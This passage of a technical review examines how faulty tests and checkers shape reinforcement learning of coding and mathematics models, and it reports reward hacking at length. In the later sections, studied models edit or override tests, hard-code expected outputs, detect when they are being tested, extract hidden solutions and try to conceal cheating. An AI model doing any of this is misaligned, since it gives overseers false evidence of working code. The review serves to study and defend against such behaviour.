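The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the reference on an input that nobody specified and still be a valid solution. The last row is closest to training, where a model does not see the reference patch. None of the figures is an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the 49 tasks were the first 50 in the dataset with one removed, and they come from only two of its 12 projects.

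Comparing the patches with the reference was essential because Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes solved the issue when it was supposed to avoid doing so. Without the excerpt, 31% of its passing patches matched the reference patch apart from comments and minor formatting. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct fix. The model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

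To find out how often wrong patches pass the tests in practice, without a deliberate attack, Rajan examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that were not identical to the reference patch, and 169 of them (19.4%) behaved differently from it on an input that the issue described.

A language model then reviewed these 169 differences and judged 60 of the patches, or 6.9% of those run, to be wrong fixes. It considered most of the others harmless, for example because they only changed the order of the results. One wrong fix should have loaded 589 components but loaded only 400, and a few others special-cased the data in the tests. A second model's review supports a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked the labels.

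In a newer training set from Nvidia, Rajan found wrong fixes in 9 of 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%). On the DeepSWE benchmark, Rajan confirmed that 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches were wrong, but another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits examined different attempts and had different rules for confirming an error. Rajan's figure is a lower bound because a patch counted as wrong only if it violated a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong.

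One remedy is to add tests that the wrong patches fail, but Rajan found that models often wrote these tests badly. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. Adding them without checking would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a safer procedure for adding tests to SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. Language models looked for wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and the researchers turned the inputs that exposed them into new tests. They kept a test only if the reference patch and every patch not labelled as wrong passed it. This left 493 tests for 143 tasks. The labels were still uncertain, because when two of the researchers checked 15 patches the models had labelled as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

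### Training on weak tests

Weak tests don't necessarily damage a model trained on them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran this comparison five times, for 400 training steps each.

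The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copy. On new problems, which Zhang scored with the larger kind of test set, it did 0.20 points worse (90% confidence interval: 0.74 points worse to 0.42 points better). Stronger tests therefore made the training reward more accurate but had little effect on what the model learned.

Some of the extra reward went to wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found real bugs in 47.6% of them. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty additional test, an input that the problem did not allow, or a time limit.

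These bugs probably did little harm because the model already wrote programs with the same kinds of wrong output before training. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed at about 15% throughout. When a right and a wrong program for the same problem both passed, they earned the same reward, so the training did not favour the wrong one. But the model wrote eight attempts at a time, and in 11.9% of the sets with at least one pass, every passing program failed the additional tests, so the reward favoured only those faulty programs.

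Zhang found similar patterns of rewarded errors in two other small models, but made no claim about larger models or longer training. In the main experiment, the copy trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on 47 new problems whose original tests were weak, so this training may have done some harm. The other two models did not clearly reproduce this result.

A developer can find weak tests before training and decide which to improve first. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This measure predicted the problems on which training would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

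### Correct patches that fail

Tests for repository tasks also reject correct code, because they were usually written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

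OpenAI had chosen these 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to them. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks outside this group.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. A correct patch that used a different function name would fail before the test could check its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were missing from the description. One original patch had fixed three issues and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

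A model can pass such a test if it has memorised the original patch. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the required parameter from a later version of the software. Training on such tests would reward this memorisation and penalise valid solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the full set), while engineers who reviewed the same 286 judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). In the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate auditor estimates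 that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

Some of the tasks OpenAI considered broken have tests that are too weak. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the tasks considered broken.

Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and classified each task by its main defect. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

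| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the harness or environment | 247 | Correct code fails |
| Test requires something the instruction does not state | 141 | Correct code fails |
| Instruction contradicts the test | 15 | Correct code fails |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Wrong code passes |
| Instruction reveals part of the solution or tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
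| Other | 21 | Varies |

Many of the changes in the first row only stopped the harness from running tests irrelevant to the task, so the total of 480 is not a count of wrong verdicts. Still, the table suggests that tests reject correct code much more often than they accept wrong code.

That impression comes partly from how people look for errors. Somebody may investigate when a correct patch fails, but a wrong patch that passes looks like a success. Rajan tried to pass the tests with wrong patches on 100 of the 642 tasks that remained after the repairs, and succeeded on 23. The engineers had already removed nearly all the tasks they knew to have weak tests, so their review had probably missed most of these weaknesses.

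### Requirements outside the tests

Even tests with none of these faults, which accept exactly those patches that fix the issue without breaking anything else, can pass a patch that ignores some of the user's instructions. Suppose a user asks a model to correct the rounding in an invoice, follow the project's naming rules and leave the configuration file alone. A patch that corrects the rounding, ignores the naming rules and rearranges the configuration file without changing its effect would pass, because the tests check what the program does, not how the code is written or which files the model changed.

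In Rajan's study, patches that passed the tests often changed behaviour beyond what was requested. Besides the 169 patches that differed from the reference on an input described in the issue, another 361 of the 873 (41%) differed only on inputs the issue did not mention. The reference patch in this dataset undoes a bug that the dataset's creators introduced, so any difference from it is also a departure from how the original software behaved. Some of these departures may be trivial.

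An early version of the SWE-Bench Pro instructions included the line "do not edit tests". Dan and colleagues removed it and made the harness undo such edits before grading. They report 44 runs in which, without this safeguard, a model's edits to stored expected outputs would have prevented the harness from installing the hidden tests. These edits may have been legitimate, since a programmer who changes a program's output often has to update the stored copy. The new harness grades the code more reliably, but it gives the same grade whether or not a model edited the test files.

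## How a pass or fail changes the model

A checker scores each response 1 or 0, and training uses many of these scores to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO compares each response with other responses to the same prompt, so the effect of a pass depends on how many of the others passed.

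### Scoring a response against its group

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, often eight, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The advantage of a response measures how much better it scored than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight responses pass, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each failing response has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Each passing response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, which would be larger if fewer responses had passed.

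| Passes among eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic update as

Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

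Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, G for the number of responses and Aᵢ for the advantage of response yᵢ to prompt x. The last term, ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), is the direction of parameter change that makes that response more probable. The same advantage applies to every token in the response, so a pass also reinforces any faulty step or unwanted remark before the answer.

If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. It therefore cannot learn from a problem it never solves. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. According to Gupta and Joshi, they are common even when the checker is correct. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43% of groups. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have uniform results. In their idealised analysis,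 Rad and colleagues likewise find that a model learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time.

GRPO usually limits how far the model moves in two ways. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has changed by a set proportion since the model generated the response. A penalty also discourages drift from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. In their survey of human feedback, Liu and colleagues write the resulting objective as the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the penalty's strength. They recommend the penalty as a protection against reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model. Some RLVR experiments make the penalty very small or omit it.

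### Random errors in the checker

GRPO makes whatever the checker accepts more probable, including false positives. To measure the effect of errors, let ρ+ be the false-positive rate (as a share of wrong responses) and ρ− the false-negative rate (as a share of correct ones). A correct response then earns 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Subtracting the group mean removes the reward that correct and wrong responses receive in common, leaving J, the pass rate of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that passes responses at random has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong responses pass more often than correct ones.

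A hypothetical checker has error rates of ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.20. Correct responses earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so J is 0.75 and the signal is three quarters as strong as with a perfect checker. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, changes this slightly. Rad and colleagues show that in a large group the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If 40% of the responses are correct, the hypothetical checker passes 35% of all responses, and the difference is 0.75/0.477 = 1.57. A perfect checker would give 2.04, so the signal keeps 77% of its strength.

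Rad and colleagues conclude from this that, as long as J is positive, errors only slow training. Training with a checker whose J is 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one but would eventually reach the same accuracy. At J = 0 the model would not improve, and below 0 it would get worse until it gave only wrong answers.

This reasoning assumes that the check's chance of error depends only on whether the response is correct. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, because training makes them more frequent.

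### Experiments with deliberate errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' results as correct and changed some of them at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

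| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J determined the direction of learning, as predicted. Even a J slightly below zero destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would eventually catch up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues do not claim that they would.

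The two settings with a J of 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. If the model solved every problem 12.8% of the time, J/σ would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because false positives make passes common and increase σ. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, since most groups would contain no passes with only false negatives. But under the same theory, the last errors disappear faster when a checker has no false negatives, so the ranking might not hold in longer training.

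Other experiments also suggest that models can learn despite many reward errors, with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi summarise *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv, Xie and colleagues inverted the rewards for every answer to some questions, so that wrong answers were rewarded and correct ones were not. With 40% of questions inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.85% without inversions. At 50%, where J averages zero, it did not learn. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions inverted, although at an average J of 0.4 it should only have learned more slowly.

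It also matters whether errors affect a whole group or single responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye inverted the rewards of up to 15% of groups while training on code, and the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points from inverting 10% of individual rewards. One possible reason is that individual errors create differences where none existed. If all eight responses are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. Inverting the whole group would turn eight fails into eight passes, and every advantage would remain zero.

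Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge. The paper's title therefore holds for moderate random errors but not for every imperfect checker.

A KL penalty can also make the loss permanent. Rad and colleagues' analysis shows that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting model. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty, a fixed training length and no clipping, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring clipping in a short further test recovered about 6 points, so the training set-up probably caused part of the drop.

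### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a checker errs can adjust the rewards to account for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections.

The backward correction replaces each reward r with (r − ρ+)/J. With the invented rates above, a pass becomes (1 − 0.05)/0.75 = 1.27 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.05)/0.75 = −0.07. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. However, dividing by a small J magnifies random variation and any error in the estimated rates.

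The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, ρ−. It gives each pass a weight of ρ− and each fail a weight of ρ− − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct responses and −0.75, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, training therefore only makes wrong responses less probable.

Neither correction works if GRPO standardises the corrected values in the usual way. In the group with two passes, the backward correction changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.27 and −0.07, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly, with a scale that does not depend on the current group.

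Researchers estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending TinyV, a small judge that Xu and colleagues developed, about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected. They trained four models this way and averaged the scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Judge only | Rules only | Rules, with some rejections rechecked | Rechecking and forward correction |
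|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 27.0% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 49.6% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 8.7% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 29.6% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rules alone. Without the correction, changing the reward whenever TinyV overturned a rejection made three of the four models worse. Using a judge for every reward scored lower than the rules on all four models and left the Llama model below its starting score.

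It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every reward does not change an idealised update on average, and the forward weights are the original rewards plus a constant. The correction matters in practice because of clipping and small groups. It also changes which groups affect the model, since a group of eight fails now receives negative weights instead of zeros. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the group standardisation.

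In another experiment, the errors depended on the format of the response. The false-positive rate was always 0.20, but the false-negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, so J was either 0.75 or 0.35. Although J was positive in both cases, uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The score reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Evidently, a positive J does not ensure that uncorrected training will improve a model when errors depend on the response format.

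Uncorrected reward errors also reduced abilities unrelated to the training problems. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on noisy rewards for mathematics, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The score stayed at 73.9% with clean rewards and changed by at most 0.3 points with either correction.

Published error figures are not always the rates used in these formulas. Cai and colleagues examined 500 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong ones. They report these errors as shares of all 500 responses (10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6%), but the false-negative rate is a share of the correct responses only. If 250 of the 500 were correct, the rule-based checker's false-negative rate would be 52/250 = 20.8%, and if 400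 were correct it would be 13%. Using 10.4% in the formula for J would make the checker look better than it is.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because a reward unrelated to correctness has a J of 0 and so should not improve a model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

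Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. They argue that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, and that Qwen's habit of reasoning in a code-like style happens to help with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) attributes this to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvements.

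*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. It also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination limited to Qwen cannot explain. It attributes these gains to the strength of the starting model.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they do not settle the question. Contamination is a good explanation for the contrast between MATH-500 and the newer competition, but it may not be the only one. The dispute affects much of the evidence about RLVR, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model. Improvement after training does not alone show that the model learned from the checker's verdicts, so Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing it with a run that uses random rewards.

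### Behaviour outside the check

Even if a final-answer check is always accurate, two responses with the same extracted answer get the same reward and, if they are in the same group, the same advantage. This holds even if one response follows every instruction in the system message and the other breaks them all.

Training can still change how often the model follows an instruction if responses that follow it pass more or less often than those that don't. Rad and colleagues describe a simple form of reweighting that makes this effect easy to calculate, although they do not apply it to instructions. For a single prompt that contains a behavioural constraint, let p be the share of responses that obey it, a1 the accuracy of those responses and a0 the accuracy of the rest.

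1. The average reward is ā = p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0.
2. A small update multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by approximately 1 + η(r − ā). Responses that score above average become more probable, and the probabilities still add up to 1.
3. The responses that obey earn a1 on average, so their new share is p[1 + η(a1 − ā)].
4. Since a1 − ā = (1 − p)(a1 − a0), the share changes by

Δp = η × p(1 − p)(a1 − a0)

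Suppose 60% of responses obey a constraint and are correct 50% of the time, while the rest are correct 70% of the time. The constraint might be a strict length limit that leaves too little room for careful working. The share of responses that obey changes by η × 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.048η, so a step size η of 0.1 would reduce it from 60% to about 59.5%. The reward doesn't measure length, but the model obeys less often because obeying makes a correct answer less likely. If a constraint made correct answers more likely, as an instruction to check the arithmetic might, the model would obey it more often.

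In the example, the share of responses that obey would level off above zero, because the same updates make both obedient and disobedient responses more accurate and so reduce the difference in accuracy between them. At the start, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of all responses are both obedient and correct, and 58% are correct. If the reweighting continued until every response was correct, the share that obey would settle at 30/58, or about 52%. It would approach zero only if obedient responses never passed.

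That can happen even when an obedient response contains the right answer, because the formula depends only on pass rates. For example, if a system message asks for plain text without LaTeX and the checker looks for an answer in `\boxed{}`, an obedient response fails even if its mathematics is correct.

When a1 = a0, the formula gives a change of zero. Following an instruction to address the user by name, for example, may not affect accuracy, in which case the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. The share can still change by chance because each update uses only a few responses. In a fuller analysis of GRPO without a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues also find that among equally rewarded kinds of correct response, the most common kind gradually displaces the others. A habit can therefore spread or disappear because of how common it was before training, even if it doesn't affect reward.

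The calculation omits the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the length-limit example, the penalty would stop the decline somewhere between 60% and 52%. But it also limits improvements, and it cannot make a model comply more often than it did at the start.

The formula also leaves out generalisation, which is a larger omission. It treats each prompt separately, but an update changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. Training on mathematics problems with no behavioural constraints could therefore affect how the model responds to a system message. The formula cannot predict the size or direction of that effect, so researchers have to measure it in trained models.

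### The tutor's four responses

In the tutor example, the system message forbids giving the final answer and the pupil asks for 17 × 24. Suppose the model writes four responses and a final-answer check compares each one with 408. Two pass, so the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5.

| Response | Follows the system message | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the working and gives 408 | No | 1 | +1 |
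| Gives only 408 | No | 1 | +1 |
| Suggests splitting 24 into 20 and 4 | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| Gives 398 | No | 0 | −1 |

The update penalises the hint as much as the wrong answer, although only the hint follows the system message. The hint is one of four responses and has a pass rate of 0, while the other three have a pass rate of 2/3, so the share of hints changes by η × 0.25 × 0.75 × (0 − 2/3) = −0.125η. As a test of whether a response follows the system message, this checker has a false-negative rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 2/3, so its J is −2/3. A reward for following the system message would instead give the hint an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other three −0.58.

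If the model gave hints in all four responses, every reward would be 0 and the group would not change the model. If one response gave 408 and the other three gave hints, the response that broke the rule would get +1.73 and each hint would get −0.58.

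## When the model exploits the check

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers at random has a J of 0.95 and slows training only slightly. A checker that accepts every response containing a particular phrase could start with the same error rate, if 5% of wrong responses happen to contain the phrase, but the model can learn to write the phrase more often. Responses with the phrase always pass and the others pass only when correct, so the reweighting formula predicts that the phrase will spread. Once every response contains it, every response passes, so the false-positive rate is 1 and J is 0.

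*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such an error systematic because it depends on some property of the response besides its correctness, such as its wording.

### Triggers planted in a checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answer, they could plant an error in the training checker and still measure each model's true accuracy. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four responses to each problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums.

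| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
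| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The LaTeX error did little harm because the models learned to use another format. The systematic false positives did much more. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every response passed by about step 50, so nearly all the advantages were zero and the models stopped improving. The false positives for "Certainly" had a similar effect, but those for "python" destroyed the ability the models had started with.

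The difference lies in what the models wrote along with each word. They came to use "Certainly" as a polite opening to mostly correct working. With "python", they began to write something that looked like a program, then made up its output and gave that as the answer.

To measure such associations, the researchers calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing it would receive from a perfect checker. A negative value means the phrase tends to appear in worse responses. They then trained OLMo3-7B many times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern.

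| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The model never exploited "let me verify" and instead learned to give correct answers without it, although the phrase would have earned the reward every time. The reweighting formula does not predict this, because it leaves out the effect of other prompts. One likely reason is that the phrase was too rare. If the responses were independent, it would appear in only about 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for "reason step by". Most updates would therefore reinforce ordinary correct answers, which seldom contained it.

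The "python" error was also harmless in some conditions. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote the word during training, so it never triggered the error. When the checker accepted responses containing "python" only half the time, neither of the two main models exploited the error.

A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the damage it will do. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, probably because it pushed them towards consistently high or low answers.

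Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify the text. Both models learned to add, but their answers would have been less satisfying to a user who had asked for English.

The researchers chose these artificial errors because they were easy to control. In the real test suites that Zhang studied, false positives did not become more common during training. Planted triggers show what can happen when a model finds an exploitable error, but they don't measure how often real checkers contain one.

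### Models that can change their own tests

Coding agents often have a more obvious way to exploit the check, because they can edit the tests that grade them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation on a small scale with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, can change both, and earns the reward if the tests pass. A separate program checks whether the model solved the original puzzle, but its result does not affect training. A response that passes the tests without solving the puzzle counts as reward hacking.

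Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they had the same opportunity to hack throughout.

The researchers then gave those six models worked examples before reinforcement learning, as developers often do. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had tampered with the tests or the puzzle when it couldn't find an answer.

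After this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%. They also solved fewer puzzles honestly than before. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. But in a further experiment with 2,000 examples, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% when at least 5% of the examples contained hacking.

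Filtering examples by whether they pass the tests is common. Here, the filter let the checker's false positives into the next model's training data as demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then made the demonstrated behaviour far more frequent.

The behaviour also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, a language model grader flagged those written only to pass them. The flagged share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had apparently learned something more general than one exploit, since Qwen2.5-7B had overridden the tests on the puzzle, but the typical exploit on HumanEval was to write the expected results into the code. The percentages are approximate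 because the grader's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In the puzzle, an honest solution also earned the reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that possibility by changing the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input.

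The instructions tell the model to follow the written task, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests are flawed, so a model that passes has almost certainly broken them. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that both the original correct patch and an empty patch fail the altered tests. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

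OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, where the ideal score was zero. It passed 54% of the conflicting version, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Models committed fewer violations on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off version. More capable models generally had higher violation rates, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Sonnet 3.7.

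Some models changed the tests despite the explicit prohibition. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that detected when it was being tested or deliberately behaved inconsistently, which a rule against editing tests would not have covered.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. When the prompt asked for a correct implementation that passed all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85%. That prompt requested two incompatible things, so it could be read as permission, but the rates stayed above 85% when the request to pass the tests was removed. They fell, to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, only when the prompt told the models to stop and report flawed tests. The wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 went from 66% with a looser prompt to 54% with the strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%.

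Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them reduced violations almost to zero but lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making them read-only preserved those scores, though it could not prevent exploits in the code itself. This was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests.

Another remedy was to let models end the task by asking for human help. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's exploitation rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

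*ImpossibleBench* measures finished models, but if its tests were used as a training reward and two of eight responses broke the instructions and passed, each of the two would have an advantage of +1.73. The other six would have −0.58, including any that stopped and correctly explained the contradiction. Tasks whose tests contradict their instructions also occur by accident, and Dan and colleagues found 15 of them in SWE-Bench Pro.

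### Exploits by models in 2026

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old, but newer models still exploit tests. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended mainly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

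| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. It exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

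Rates still vary widely between models. Gupta and Joshi cite the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which 13 frontier models used tools on tasks graded by scripts and exploited the graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model.

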